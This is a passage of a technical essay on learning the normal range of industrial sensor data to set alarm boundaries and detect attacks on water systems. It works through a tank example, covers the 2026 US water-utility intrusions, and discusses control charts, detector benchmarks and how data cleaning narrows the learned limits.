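# Learning the normal range of sensor data to set boundary values and detect attacks

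## Sensor data, learned baselines and the attacks they should reveal

Industrial plants continuously measure levels, pressures, flows, temperatures, valve positions and pump states. To detect tampering, engineers can record these measurements while the plant runs normally, find the usual range of each, and set limits slightly beyond it. A reading outside the limits raises an alarm, and somebody then has to find out whether an attacker, a broken part or a change of routine caused it. Security researchers call the general method anomaly detection and have studied it most closely in industrial control systems, the computers that run water works, power stations and factories.

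The method assumes that attacks make a system behave in a distinctly different way from benign activity, which Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues (2022), in *IPAL*, state as an assumption of intrusion detection as a whole. They surveyed 53 industrial detection systems and explain why learned baselines suit plants better than offices. Office traffic fluctuates widely, but the same malware turns up in many offices, so a list of known attack signs works fairly well there. A plant's behavior repeats day after day, but attackers tend to design their attack for that one plant. They may even send legitimate commands at the wrong moment, which a list of forbidden commands won't catch. Industrial detectors therefore usually learn how one facility behaves and alert on departures from that.

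### A tank, a valve, a pump and a controller

A water tank with a floor area of two square metres can serve as an example. An inlet valve lets in 60 litres a minute when open, and a pump draws out 20 litres a minute for the next stage of treatment. A sensor measures the level. A controller opens the valve when the level falls to 50 cm and closes it at 80 cm. With the pump running, the level rises 2 cm a minute for 15 minutes, falls 1 cm a minute for 30, and then the cycle repeats. The controller stops the pump below 25 cm because it could run dry. The tank overflows at 120 cm.

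The path from sensor to controller to valve to water and back to the sensor is a control loop. The controller is typically a programmable logic controller (PLC), which *Recent Cyber Attacks on US Infrastructure Underscore Vulnerability of Critical US Systems* (2024), from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, describes as a small industrial computer that runs specific physical subprocesses. The tank is a simplified example of a real use. Water utilities use PLCs to switch pumps on and off to fill tanks and reservoirs, among other purposes, according to *Exploitation of Unitronics PLCs used in Water and Wastewater Systems* (2023), an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

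Each reading passes up through several layers of equipment, which CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and seven other agencies describe in guidance issued in December 2025. The sensor, valve and pump are at the bottom, and the PLC is one layer above them. The next layer contains the supervisory system (SCADA), which gathers data from the plant's controllers, and the human machine interface (HMI), which is the operator's screen. Above that, a database called a historian keeps the long time-stamped record, and copies may go on to the business network for analysis. The operator watches the HMI and the engineer who builds a baseline works from the historian, so both depend on what the PLC passes up.

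### Baseline, boundary value, residual

The process data consist of the time-stamped readings, the states of the valve and pump, and the set values (here 50 and 80 cm). Suppose the engineers take four weeks of data that they believe to be normal as the training record. The level in this record runs from 49 to 82 cm, slightly beyond the set values, because the valve takes a few seconds to move and the surface ripples. Normal variation means changes like these, which occur without any fault, attack or alteration of the process. The baseline is the description of normal behaviour that the engineers derive from the record. In the simplest case, it is two numbers, 49 and 82.

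The engineers then add a margin and set boundary values at 47 and 84 cm. A reading outside this range raises an alarm, which is false if the plant was running normally. The false alarm rate is the share of normal readings that raise an alarm, or the number of false alarms per day. Even a small share can be a nuisance. At one reading a minute, a rate of one in a thousand gives about ten false alarms a week from a single sensor.

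Boundary values are learned from the recorded data, while the safety limits of 25 and 120 cm depend on what the pump and tank can withstand. A level of 95 cm crosses a boundary value but does no harm, because it is within the safety limits.

A slightly better baseline also uses the physics:

expected level = last level + (inflow − outflow) × time ÷ floor area

With the valve open, the pump running and the last reading at 62 cm, the model predicts 64 cm a minute later. If the sensor then reads 64.3 cm, the difference of 0.3 cm is the residual. Engineers can set boundary values on residuals as well as on readings, for example at ±1 cm. If an attacker freezes the reading at 62 cm while the tank is filling, the recorded level stays within its normal range, so the boundaries at 47 and 84 cm trigger no alarm. But the residual is −2 cm every minute, which is outside its ±1 cm boundary.

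Plants can use a baseline both to detect attacks on the process and to check the data that enters an AI model. Suppose the utility trains a model on the same four weeks of data to predict pump wear from the level and the flow. A level of 110 cm lies outside everything the model learned from, so its prediction deserves less trust whether the cause is an attacker or a stuck valve. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that a model can lose accuracy when it receives data that its training data did not represent, and they advise operators to set thresholds for falling back to non-AI systems. This input check cannot replace an attack detector, because legitimate readings from an unusual day can fail it and an attacker can pass it by keeping the readings within range.

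### Why attackers change readings and settings

A controller acts on the numbers it receives. In the frozen-reading case, it keeps the valve open because the reading never reaches 80 cm, and the tank overflows after 29 minutes without anyone having touched the valve. Changing a set value can also cause an overflow. If the valve closes at 130 cm instead of 80, the tank overflows even though the sensor reports the level correctly. Falsifying the operator's screen delays the discovery of either attack.

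Attackers have used several of these methods on real plants. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory of seven US agencies, describes a campaign that had disrupted PLCs in water, energy and local government since at least March 2026. The attackers copied project files, which hold a controller's program and settings, then altered or deleted parts of the logic and changed the data on operator displays. Some changes disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without warning the operators. At one victim, the new file kept the program's normal downstream function and overrode only the instructions that held the process within safe limits.

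That last case is hard to detect with a learned baseline. In the tank, the valve and pump would cycle as before, but the cut-out at 25 cm would be gone. The process data would look normal until the level fell that low.

### The attacks on US water systems in summer 2026

A second wave began in late July. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), which the two agencies issued on 30 July, states that utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents since 27 July. In Minnesota alone, attackers targeted more than 30 water systems, according to state officials cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By late August, CISA had confirmed malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed water systems in July, most commonly through PLCs wired straight to a cellular modem, as SecureWorld's *Over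 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports. In December, McLaughlin (2026), in *Hacks on water facilities more widespread than previously thought, new research finds*, reported experts' findings that the hackers had compromised hundreds of US facilities over the summer and hit thousands of devices in more than two dozen countries. These figures do not contradict one another because they cover different things (utilities that reported incidents, systems that were targeted and facilities that were compromised). The FBI and EPA did not say who was responsible, but Jones (2026), in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign against US water*, reports that Iran-linked groups are suspected.

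The attackers mostly reached the controllers over the internet and changed their network addresses and passwords, a cruder method than falsifying a level reading. Operators could no longer monitor the equipment and in some cases could not control it. The FBI and EPA list loss of pressure and flooding among the effects. Low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026) reported that some utilities issued boil-water notices and switched to manual operation. CISA observed that the targets included organisations with mature security programmes, according to *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* (2026) from WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing centre.

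We can only infer whether process readings could have shown any of this, because the FBI and EPA describe what the attackers changed and what the operators lost, but not what the data looked like.

Changing a controller's address or password does not itself change the water level in the tank, so the recorded level would not cross 47 or 84 cm. Instead, the readings would stop, or the historian would keep repeating the last one. An alarm for missing data would catch this at once without a baseline. Boundary values could help only later and indirectly, if a pressure sensor on another controller that was still connected recorded a drop in pressure.

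Sensor data is more likely to reveal altered logic, since a changed program may change how the valve and pump behave. But the one organisation that the FBI and EPA mention here found its modified project files by noticing discrepancies in the control program across several sites, rather than in sensor readings.

The Colorado attacks come closest to what learned baselines are meant to detect. In August, the hackers changed equipment settings, disabled alarms and remote access, and altered pumping cycles, according to a spokesperson for the governor in The Jerusalem Post's *Foreign hackers manipulated Colorado water systems in August attacks*. An altered cycle leaves a trace in process data, though a simple check may miss it. If an attacker moves the tank's set values from 50 and 80 cm to 60 and 70, the level stays within its boundaries, but the filling cycle shrinks from 45 minutes to 15.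 A baseline of only the highest and lowest levels would never flag this, but one that also includes cycle length would do so within the hour.

A case in Georgia shows a different difficulty, that of establishing the cause of an obvious disruption. *Georgia water systems were hacked. Were minicomputers the way in?* (Kann and Yamanouchi, 2026) reports that parts of Clayton County lost water for a time, and that officials were still investigating the disruption as a possible cyberattack the following week.

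The FBI and EPA told utilities to take PLCs off the public internet, set strong passwords, restrict which devices may talk to a controller, compare the running program with a known good copy, and maintain the ability to run the plant by hand. They did not list a learned baseline of sensor readings. That seems right for this campaign, since the attackers got in through an exposed device, and closing off that access costs far less than modelling a plant.

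### What the nine agencies ask for

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC is closer to the subject. Its co-authors include the US National Security Agency, the FBI, and the cyber security agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is for operators adding AI to operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. Much of it concerns procurement and governance, but the part on monitoring has four recommendations relevant to baselines.

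Operators should establish and maintain a known good state, or thresholds for safe behaviour, so they can tell when to do maintenance or restore from a backup. They should also set safe operating bounds for devices, which can reveal both security risks and an AI model that is losing accuracy. They should use anomaly detection, and can move from fixed set points towards detecting subtler faults as their practice matures. They should know where the system fails, including how many false positives to expect and how that compares with the base rate of true positives, because when real events are rare, even a good detector's alarms may be mostly false.

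The agencies illustrate this with a model that recommends maintenance times. The model can read plant data but cannot change anything, and a statistical check flags outliers among the downtimes it predicts. The boundary here applies to the model's output rather than to a sensor. The agencies also warn that false alarms distract operators and can cause needless shutdowns, and that a central store of process data could help an attacker plan a more precise attack.

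This is sensible advice on what a plant should have in place, but the agencies give no method for computing a bound and no acceptable rate of false alarms. "Safe operating bounds" could mean either the tank's 25 and 120 cm or its 47 and 84 cm. These limits have different justifications, and an operator who confuses them will either raise alarms over harmless levels or fail to react until the tank overflows.

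### Test plants and premises

Utilities seldom publish process data recorded during an attack, so researchers mostly work with four substitutes. SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) comes from a small working treatment plant that the Singapore University of Technology and Design built for security research, and WADI (Water Distribution) comes from a companion plant there that models a supply network. HAI comes from a South Korean test installation that couples real boiler, turbine and water-treatment equipment to a simulation of power generation. BATADAL, the "Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms", was a competition on simulated data from a fictional town's water network. The organisers of all four staged the attacks themselves and know when each began and ended, so detectors can be scored. Wolsing and colleagues warn that relying on a few datasets, such as SWaT, steers detectors towards the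 quirks of those plants. SWaT's staged attacks, which mostly falsify readings or actuator commands, also differ from those of July 2026, when attackers mostly cut controllers off.

An engineer who treats a crossed boundary as a sign of attack is relying on five premises:

1. Normal operation has a range that engineers can describe.
2. The training record, once cleaned, shows that range.
3. Engineers can draw boundaries round the range that raise few false alarms.
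4. Attacks push the data outside those boundaries.
5. Operators can tell an alarm that an attack caused from one that a fault or a legitimate change caused.

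## What counts as normal variation

The first premise, that normal operation has a range engineers can describe, is easy to accept for the water tank because its level rises and falls in the same way every 45 minutes and stayed between 49 and 82 cm for four weeks. A real plant performs several operations, some of them only once a week or once a year. Whether the premise holds depends on what causes the variation and how much of it the training record contains.

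### Where the variation comes from

Most of the variation in the tank's level comes from the process cycle, in which the controller raises and lowers the water by 30 cm. Measurement noise is much smaller. Because of ripples on the surface and fluctuations in the sensor's electronics, two readings a second apart may differ by a few millimetres even though the amount of water has barely changed.

Demand varies over the day and the season. If households draw more water in the morning and the pump delivers 25 litres a minute instead of 20, the level rises more slowly and falls faster, and the cycle shortens from 45 minutes to about 41, but the highest and lowest levels don't change. Pumps wear even more gradually. A worn pump that delivers only 18 litres a minute lengthens the cycle to nearly 48 minutes, but four weeks of data would hardly show this happening. A plant also changes operating mode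 when it starts up or washes a filter, and then the usual pattern may not apply.

A baseline can remove the variation it explains. The tank model from the previous section predicts the cycle, so its residual contains mostly noise and small errors in the assumed flows. The busy morning adds −0.25 cm a minute to the residual, well within the ±1 cm boundary.

Variation that a baseline doesn't capture makes detection harder. In *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS* (industrial control systems), Lenz, Raab and colleagues (2026) applied a detector based on a large language model to the individual stages of SWaT, the Singapore treatment plant. It raised nearly constant alerts on every stage except one, where the data varied comparatively little. They also cite research suggesting that industrial control systems may be less deterministic than often assumed, which directly challenges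 the first premise.

### Chance causes and assignable causes

A century ago, manufacturers had to decide which variation to ignore. Around 1920 the Western Electric Company, which made telephone equipment, learned that repeatedly adjusting a process to correct departures from the average could make the output more variable, according to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Shewhart, Walter Andrew* (2008). The company gave the problem to the physicist Walter Shewhart, who in 1924 devised the control chart, a plot of measurements in time order with one limit above the average and one below. Shewhart distinguished chance causes, which produce the random variation built into a process, from assignable causes, which are worth finding and removing. The standards organisation ASTM also uses the newer names "common" and "special" causes. According to ASTM, a special cause appears as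 a spike, a shift, a trend or a change in how much the output varies.

The line between chance and assignable causes is economic. Shewhart (1939), in *Statistical Method from the Viewpoint of Quality Control*, defined an assignable cause as one that experiment can find "without costing more than it is worth to find it". He added that an assignable cause today might not be one tomorrow if the costs change. Enough instruments could trace each ripple in the tank to a vibration in the pipework, but no utility would pay for that, so the ripples count as chance. An explanation is worth more when a deviation could be an attack, so a security engineer may reasonably investigate one that a quality engineer would leave alone.

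Shewhart's assignable causes occur in both normal and abnormal operation. A filter wash has an obvious assignable cause, because somebody started it, but it is part of normal variation. An attack is also an assignable cause. A control chart may therefore flag both, and telling them apart requires knowledge of the plant.

Shewhart modelled pure chance as repeated draws from a bowl of numbered chips, with each chip put back and the bowl thoroughly mixed before the next draw. He found that almost all real data taken under "presumably the same essential conditions" failed to behave like these draws. This matters for a training record because it usually begins with an engineer's judgement that the plant ran normally for four weeks. Shewhart thought such judgements were indispensable but wanted a numerical test as well.

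He also insisted on looking at the order of the data. Nine measurements of the density of oxygen look suspicious when listed from 1.42891 up to 1.42900, because they never fall. In the order the experimenters obtained them, the same values rise and fall and look random. Their average and spread are the same in both lists.

### Describing the range in numbers

Engineers usually summarise a signal with a few statistics, and each of them discards something. The mean is the sum of the readings divided by their number, n. The standard deviation measures the typical distance from the mean:

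standard deviation = √[sum of (reading − mean)² ÷ (n − 1)]

A quantile is the value below which a given share of the readings fall, so 99% of readings lie below the 99% quantile. The median is the 50% quantile. To get the median absolute deviation (MAD), the engineer takes each reading's distance from the median and finds the median of those distances. Autocorrelation compares the signal with itself some time later, a delay known as the lag:

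autocorrelation at lag k = sum of (reading − mean) × (reading k steps later − mean) ÷ sum of (reading − mean)²

It is close to 1 when readings that far apart tend to lie on the same side of the mean, near 0 when they are unrelated, and negative when they tend to lie on opposite sides.

The table below gives these statistics for the tank, ignoring noise, in its normal state and after two changes. The first change moves the set values to 60 and 70 cm, as in the earlier example. The second doubles both the inflow and the outflow, so the tank goes through the same levels twice as fast.

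| | Normal | Set values 60 and 70 cm | Both flows doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (cm) | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Standard deviation (cm) | 8.7 | 2.9 | 8.7 |
| 99% quantile (cm) | 79.7 | 69.9 | 79.7 |
| Median absolute deviation (cm) | 7.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Autocorrelation at 10 minutes | 0.11 | −0.50 | −0.83 |

The mean can stay almost the same while the variation around it grows. Lenz and colleagues measured the time between data packets in a simulated control network. On one link, the mean was 46.06 milliseconds over a wired connection and 45.97 over a disturbed wireless channel, but the standard deviation rose from 0.37 to 1.47 milliseconds. They warn that a detector that relies on timing could mistake the poor channel for an attack.

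Standard deviation doesn't reflect the shape of the data. A range of three standard deviations either side of the tank's mean would run from 39 to 91 cm, although the normal level never comes close to either limit. Standard deviation is also very sensitive to extreme values, because it squares each value's distance from the mean. *Measures of Scale*, from the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), illustrates this with 10,000 random numbers from a Cauchy distribution, in which extreme values are common. Their standard deviation is 998, while their MAD is 1.16.

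MAD is a less safe choice than it looks, mainly because rare events may not affect it at all, even when they are legitimate. A quantile has a similar weakness, because it doesn't show how far the readings beyond it go. Engineers also often convert MAD to the scale of the standard deviation. NIST's *Median Absolute Deviation* divides it by 0.6745, which makes the two roughly equal for data that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The tank's level doesn't follow one, and the conversion gives 11.1 cm, while the standard deviation is 8.7 cm.

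Only autocorrelation changes when the tank cycles twice as fast. However, adding 5 cm to every reading would not change it, and because it is an average over the whole record, a single odd cycle would barely affect it. A usable baseline therefore needs at least one statistic for the position of the data, one for their spread and one for their order in time.

### Recorded, specified and safe limits

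A baseline describes what the data have shown, which may differ from what the product specification allows. Suppose the next treatment stage needs a steady feed pressure, which the tank provides at any level between 40 and 100 cm. The plant now has three pairs of limits:

| Limit | Tank level | What it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary values | 47 and 84 cm | The training record, plus a margin |
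| Specification limits | 40 and 100 cm | What the next stage needs |
| Safety limits | 25 and 120 cm | What the pump and tank can withstand |

A level of 90 cm is unusual but acceptable. At 110 cm the tank is no longer working as intended, but it has not overflowed. Shewhart similarly placed his action limits inside a product's tolerance limits. An item between the two sets of limits still passed inspection, but it gave the manufacturer a reason to examine the process before it produced worse items.

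A process's natural range doesn't always fit within its specification limits. NIST's *What is Process Capability?* gives an example with a specification of 8 to 20, a process average of 16 and a standard deviation of 2. Three standard deviations either side of the average give a natural range of 10 to 22, which extends past the upper limit. If the values follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of them exceed 20 even when the process is running as usual. A baseline learned from this process would accept bad product as normal. Recording more data wouldn't help, because specification and safety limits have to come from people who know what the customer needs and what the equipment can withstand.

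### Rare events, idle valves and old faults

Water plants clean their filters by pumping water backwards through them. Suppose one plant does this for 20 minutes each week, at 300 litres a minute, and a meter on the wash line reads zero the rest of the time. The wash accounts for 0.2% of the readings, so the median, the median absolute deviation and the 99% quantile are all zero. The mean is 0.6 litres a minute and the standard deviation is about 13, so an ordinary wash is about 22 standard deviations above the mean. Of the common summaries, only the maximum shows clearly that washing is part of normal operation.

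Start-ups pose the opposite danger because each one raises a false alarm. When operators refill the empty tank with the pump off, the level rises 3 cm a minute and stays below the 47 cm boundary for almost 16 minutes. If the engineers added some start-ups to the training record, the observed range would run from 0 to 82 cm, and the lower boundary would no longer warn of a draining tank.

Using a separate baseline for each operating mode avoids this. Shewhart similarly advised grouping factory measurements by the conditions behind them, such as humidity, tool wear or the source of raw material, before comparing their sizes. For the tank, a low level would be normal during a start-up and abnormal otherwise. The detector then needs a record of the plant's current mode. If that record comes from the controller, an attacker who can falsify the mode can also choose the baseline, so it is useful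 to check the mode against a maintenance schedule kept elsewhere.

A valve that never moved during recording provides almost no data on its normal variation. Its range is a single value, its standard deviation is zero, and its autocorrelation is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. Any movement will look abnormal. That may be right for a drain valve that operators open only when they dismantle the tank, but wrong for an emergency supply valve that opens in a drought. Both valves produce the same constant readings, so the engineers have to ask the operators or consult the plant's drawings to tell which kind they have. Even then, the record contains no example of how the level and flow respond when the valve opens.

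The plant may also have been faulty from the start. The American Society for Quality's *Control Chart* warns of this and treats limits calculated from the first 20 points as conditional. It recommends recalculating them once there are at least 20 consecutive points from a period when the process was in control. Checking the record against itself like this can reveal a fault that began or ended during the recording, but it may miss a constant one.

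Suppose the tank's level sensor has read 5 cm too high for years. The controller acts on the reading, so it still switches the valve at an indicated 50 and 80 cm, and the recorded level still ranges from 49 to 82 cm. The true level ranges from 44 to 77 cm. No statistic of the level readings reveals the error, because the controller has adjusted the process to fit it. A technician would have to find it by measuring the water with a stick. The error also means that the safety cut-out stops the pump at a true level of 20 cm instead of 25.

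### How long to record

Suppose the engineers use the lowest and highest readings as the observed range. A simple result gives the chance that the next reading falls outside it. Take n past readings and one new one, all independent and from the same continuous distribution. Each of the n + 1 readings is equally likely to be the largest, so the new one is the largest with probability 1/(n + 1). It is the smallest with the same probability. The chance that it falls outside the old range is therefore

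2 ÷ (n + 1)

or about 0.2% for n = 1,000. The shape of the distribution doesn't matter. It does have to be continuous, so the result doesn't apply to a valve that is either open or shut.

A chance of 0.2% seems small until readings accumulate. RDocumentation's *predIntNpar*, a manual page for a function in the statistical language R, gives the probability that the next m readings all stay within the range:

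n(n − 1) ÷ [(n + m)(n + m − 1)]

With 20 past readings, the next reading has a 90% probability of staying within their range, but the probability that the next five all do so is only 63%. With 1,000 past readings and 1,000 new ones, it is 25%. The expression is close to [n ÷ (n + m)]² when the numbers are large, so the probability depends on the ratio of recording time to monitoring time. To have a 90% chance that every reading stays within the raw range for a whole year, the plant would need more than 18 years of recordings. Engineers therefore widen the observed range by a margin, and a later section covers how they choose it.

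All this assumes that readings are independent, but sensor readings taken a second apart are far from it. A week at one reading a second gives 604,800 rows. While the tank fills, its level rises by about 0.03 cm from one row to the next, so each row mostly repeats the one before. For estimating the mean of a signal whose autocorrelation falls steadily with the lag, a common approximation is that n rows are equivalent to n(1 − r) ÷ (1 + r) independent readings, where r is the autocorrelation between neighbouring rows. At r = 0.99, the 604,800 rows are equivalent to about 3,000 independent readings.

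Even this figure is too generous for slower kinds of variation. The number of independent observations in the same file depends on what the engineer wants to learn from it:

| Quantity | Observations in one week | Chance that the next falls outside the observed range |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 604,800 at most | 0.0003% |
| Highest level in a filling cycle | 224 | 0.9% |
| Highest demand in a day | 7 | 25% |
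| Highest flow in a weekly filter wash | 1 | 100% |

The last figure is correct because one wash gives a range of zero width, and the next wash will almost certainly differ from it slightly. After four weekly washes, the chance that the next one falls outside the range is still 40%, and bringing it below 1% would take nearly four years. Logging ten times a second would give ten times as many rows but no more cycles, days or washes. Even the count of seven days overstates the evidence on demand, because a Sunday and a Monday can hardly be treated as draws from the same distribution. The file covers less than 2% of a year, so it contains almost no information about the seasons.

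The variety of the normal data can therefore matter more than the amount. *Closing the Loop* (2026), on detecting anomalies in the network traffic of internet-connected devices, cites a result by Hamza and colleagues. Their model was less than 50% accurate after two days of normal data, and over 96% accurate after one more day that included new device states. These figures don't carry over to a water plant, but the filter wash creates the same problem.

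The recording time depends on the plant, because the record should contain several examples of each operating mode that the baseline has to cover. The rarest mode usually determines how long that takes. Engineers can shorten the recording by washing a filter more often than necessary, restarting a stage, or moving idle valves. Recording for longer has a drawback, since the process may change in the meantime.

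### Four detectors on three plants

Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems*, tested how much detectors depend on their training data and settings. They first tested two standard classifiers that learn from labelled attacks, a random forest and a support vector machine. The data came from a miniature gas pipeline and included 60,048 attack samples of 35 types. The random forest found 98.7% of the attack samples in the test data when trained on about 48,000 attack samples, but about 44% when trained on 5,000. It needed only three examples to detect an attack that used a command never seen in normal traffic, but it kept needing more examples of falsified sensor readings. No working plant could collect so many attacks on itself, which is a strong reason to learn from normal data instead.

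They then took four detectors that learn only from normal data:

- MinMax records the lowest and highest value of each sensor and widens the range by a margin, much like the tank's boundary values.
- Invariant searches the data for rules that always hold, such as a tank's level rising when its inlet valve opens.
- TABOR combines a model of how long each phase of a signal lasts with a probability model linking the signals and a check on their range.
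- Seq2SeqNN is a neural network that predicts the next readings and raises an alarm when the actual ones differ too much.

The tests used SWaT with 36 attacks, WADI with 14 and the simulated BATADAL network with 12. Wolsing and colleagues scored each detector by precision (the share of alarms that were correct), recall (the share of attacks found) and F1 score. The F1 score combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and a perfect score is 1.

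To measure how much training data each detector needs, they gave it its best settings, then shortened the training record step by step, each time retraining the detector and testing it on the full set of attacks. MinMax maintained its performance on SWaT and BATADAL until less than about 40% of the record remained, and on WADI until about 20%. Invariant did well on SWaT with only a quarter of the data, but needed nearly all of it on WADI. Seq2SeqNN did poorly on SWaT at every record length, and lost much of its performance on the other datasets once half the data was removed. On SWaT, TABOR's score dropped at some record lengths and then recovered, because slightly different data led it to learn a different model.

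Scores often fell suddenly instead of declining with each cut. Wolsing and colleagues infer that the shortened record no longer contained a particular event, which seemed to differ between detectors. For SWaT, they also suggest that detectors missed one attack that is much longer than the rest, which lowers the F1 score. That explanation fits MinMax less well, because a shorter record can only narrow the range between its minimum and maximum, which should produce more false alarms rather than more missed attacks. A missing normal event therefore seems the likelier cause for MinMax. The amount of data needed could not be predicted from the detector alone or from the plant's complexity, and they conclude that engineers have to judge it case by case.

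The detectors' settings mattered at least as much. Wolsing and colleagues tried up to 10,000 random combinations of settings for each detector on each dataset, though far fewer for the slowest (one Invariant configuration on SWaT took up to eleven days to train). MinMax's precision on SWaT ranged from 0.13 to 0.99, but most combinations worked well, and its median F1 score of 0.80 was close to its best of 0.82. TABOR's median F1 score was 0.15 and its best was 0.79, so an engineer who picked its settings without attack data would probably get a poor detector.

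This also affects how to read published results. MinMax's published F1 score on SWaT, 0.78, is close to what a random choice of settings gives. Invariant's published recall was 0.79 on SWaT and 0.47 on WADI, above the medians of 0.70 and 0.20. Wolsing and colleagues infer that its developers had tuned it. Such tuning requires recorded attacks, which a utility rarely has.

The utility may gain little by borrowing settings from a test plant. Wolsing and colleagues took each detector's ten best combinations of settings on one dataset and applied them to the other two, using the nearest tested combination where the exact one had not been tested. On average, the typical F1 score was 0.18 below the best achievable on the new plant and no better than with randomly chosen settings. Invariant's settings from SWaT did beat random ones on WADI, scoring 0.35 against 0.25, though the best settings scored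 0.50. TABOR's settings from WADI scored only 0.23 on SWaT, where 0.79 was possible.

Differences between the test plants may explain part of this. *Between Zeros and Ones* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues, 2026) compared the SWaT, WADI and HAI datasets and found that their behaviour barely overlaps. Repetition dominates WADI, for instance, while frozen readings are characteristic of SWaT. A utility with no attack data of its own has to choose settings using its normal record, from which it can measure how many false alarms a setting raises but not how many attacks it would catch.

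## How cleaning the source data changes the boundaries

The second premise is that the training record, once cleaned, shows the range of normal operation. Engineers seldom learn a baseline from raw historian data. They delete odd readings, fill gaps, smooth out noise and leave out whole signals or days, often just to get a model to train properly. Each step changes the variation they measure and therefore the boundary values, and several common steps make the limits too narrow.

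### Outliers, gaps and smoothing

The effects are easiest to calculate for a steady signal. Suppose the feed pressure behind the tank averages 4 bar, with normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 bar. The engineers set boundary values three standard deviations either side of the mean, at 3.7 and 4.3 bar. About 0.27% of normal readings fall outside these boundaries, which gives about four false alarms a day at one reading a minute.

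Now suppose they first delete every reading more than two standard deviations from the mean, on the theory that these are errors. That removes 4.6% of the readings, all of them genuine. The formula for a truncated normal distribution gives the spread of the rest:

remaining standard deviation = original × √[1 − 2cφ(c) ÷ p]

Here c is the cut in standard deviations (2), φ(c) is the height of the standard bell curve at c (0.054), and p is the share of readings kept (0.954). The standard deviation of the cleaned data is 0.88 of the original. A limit set at three measured standard deviations is therefore only 2.64 true standard deviations from the mean, and the false alarm rate triples to 0.83%. If the engineers run the same rule again on the cleaned data, it deletes more good readings and the rate rises to 1.4%. A single cut at three standard deviations would have done little harm, giving a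 false alarm rate of 0.31%.

Filling gaps with the mean also narrows the limits, because the filled values don't deviate from the mean. If a tenth of the pressure readings are missing, the measured standard deviation shrinks by a factor of √0.9, to 0.095 bar. The same method can widen the limit on how fast the tank's level changes. A filled value of 65 cm among readings near 78 cm creates a jump of 13 cm in a minute, although the level never rises faster than 2 cm a minute, and the limit would have to be wide enough to include that jump.

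Linear interpolation, which draws a straight line across the gap, avoids such jumps. *IstGPT* (2026) describes a detector that fills gaps in plant logs this way because industrial signals are roughly linear over short intervals. The tank's level is also roughly linear, except where it changes direction. If a six-minute gap begins two minutes before the peak and the level is 76 cm at both ends, the line stays at 76 cm. The 80 cm peak disappears, and the sensor appears to have frozen. Interpolation also needs the reading after the gap, which a live detector doesn't yet have.

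*MADICS* (Perales Gómez, Fernández Maimó and colleagues, 2020), a step-by-step method for building industrial detectors, advises against both filling missing values with the mean and deleting the affected rows. A mean makes no sense for a valve that is either open or closed, and a missing value may be a sign of an attack, such as one that halts the valve's controller. The paper recommends marking the value as invalid or adding a column that records whether it is valid. The water attacks of summer 2026 support this advice, because utilities lost contact with their controllers.

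Smoothing narrows the limits far more than either of the other steps. If the engineers replace the pressure readings with averages of ten, and the noise in neighbouring readings is independent, the standard deviation falls by a factor of √10. The new limits suit averages, but they lie only 0.95 of the raw readings' standard deviation from the mean, so 34% of raw readings would raise an alarm.

| Treatment of the pressure record | Measured standard deviation (bar) | Boundary values (bar) | Raw readings outside | False alarms a day |
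|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.100 | 3.70 and 4.30 | 0.27% | 4 |
| Readings beyond 2 standard deviations deleted | 0.088 | 3.74 and 4.26 | 0.83% | 12 |
| 10% of readings missing, filled with the mean | 0.095 | 3.72 and 4.28 | 0.44% | 6 |
| Averages of ten readings | 0.032 | 3.91 and 4.09 | 34% | 490 |

An engineer would notice 490 alarms a day, but the opposite mismatch is easier to overlook. Limits learned from raw readings and applied to averages produce almost no alarms, even during many attacks.

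When engineers smooth both the training record and the live data, they can detect small lasting changes better. If an attacker raises the pressure by 0.1 bar, each raw reading has a 2.3% chance of crossing its boundary, while each average of ten readings has a 56% chance of crossing its own. However, smoothing makes short events harder to detect. *Quantum-Hybrid Support Vector Machines for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) describes smoothing with a moving average of 60 samples. A surge of 1 bar lasting two samples is ten standard deviations high in the raw pressure data, but it raises a 60-sample average by only 0.033 bar, which is within that average's boundary of 0.039 bar.

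### Down-sampling and compression

Down-sampling means keeping only some of the readings, such as every fifth one. Kravchik and Shabtai (2019), in *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks*, down-sampled SWaT data to five-second intervals and WADI data to ten-second intervals, partly to reduce computation and partly to stop their models from memorising the data. This doesn't change the standard deviation of steady noise, but it can miss extremes. At five-second intervals, a three-second pressure surge has a 40% chance of falling between readings. A boundary based on the highest recorded value is then more likely to be too low for live data at one reading a second. Changes between consecutive rows also grow, because a tank's level can rise five times as far in five seconds as in one. A limit on the change per row is therefore valid only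 at the sampling rate used to learn it.

The plant's historian may already have dropped some readings. Many historians save space by storing a new value only when the reading has moved more than a set amount, called a dead band, from the last stored value. With a dead band of 0.5 cm, the historian records the tank's filling cycle almost fully but omits ripples of a few millimetres. If the tank stands idle overnight, the exported level is a flat line with a standard deviation of zero. Limits learned from those nights would trigger an alarm at the first ripple in live data taken straight from the controller.

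A check for frozen readings has the opposite problem. The record contains many long flat stretches that were normal, so the check has to tolerate them, and an attacker who freezes the reading during an idle period produces the same flat line. Later cleaning cannot restore the small variations that the dead band removed. Engineers can only ask what the dead band was and, ideally, record some weeks without it.

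### Constant signals, duplicate signals and start-ups

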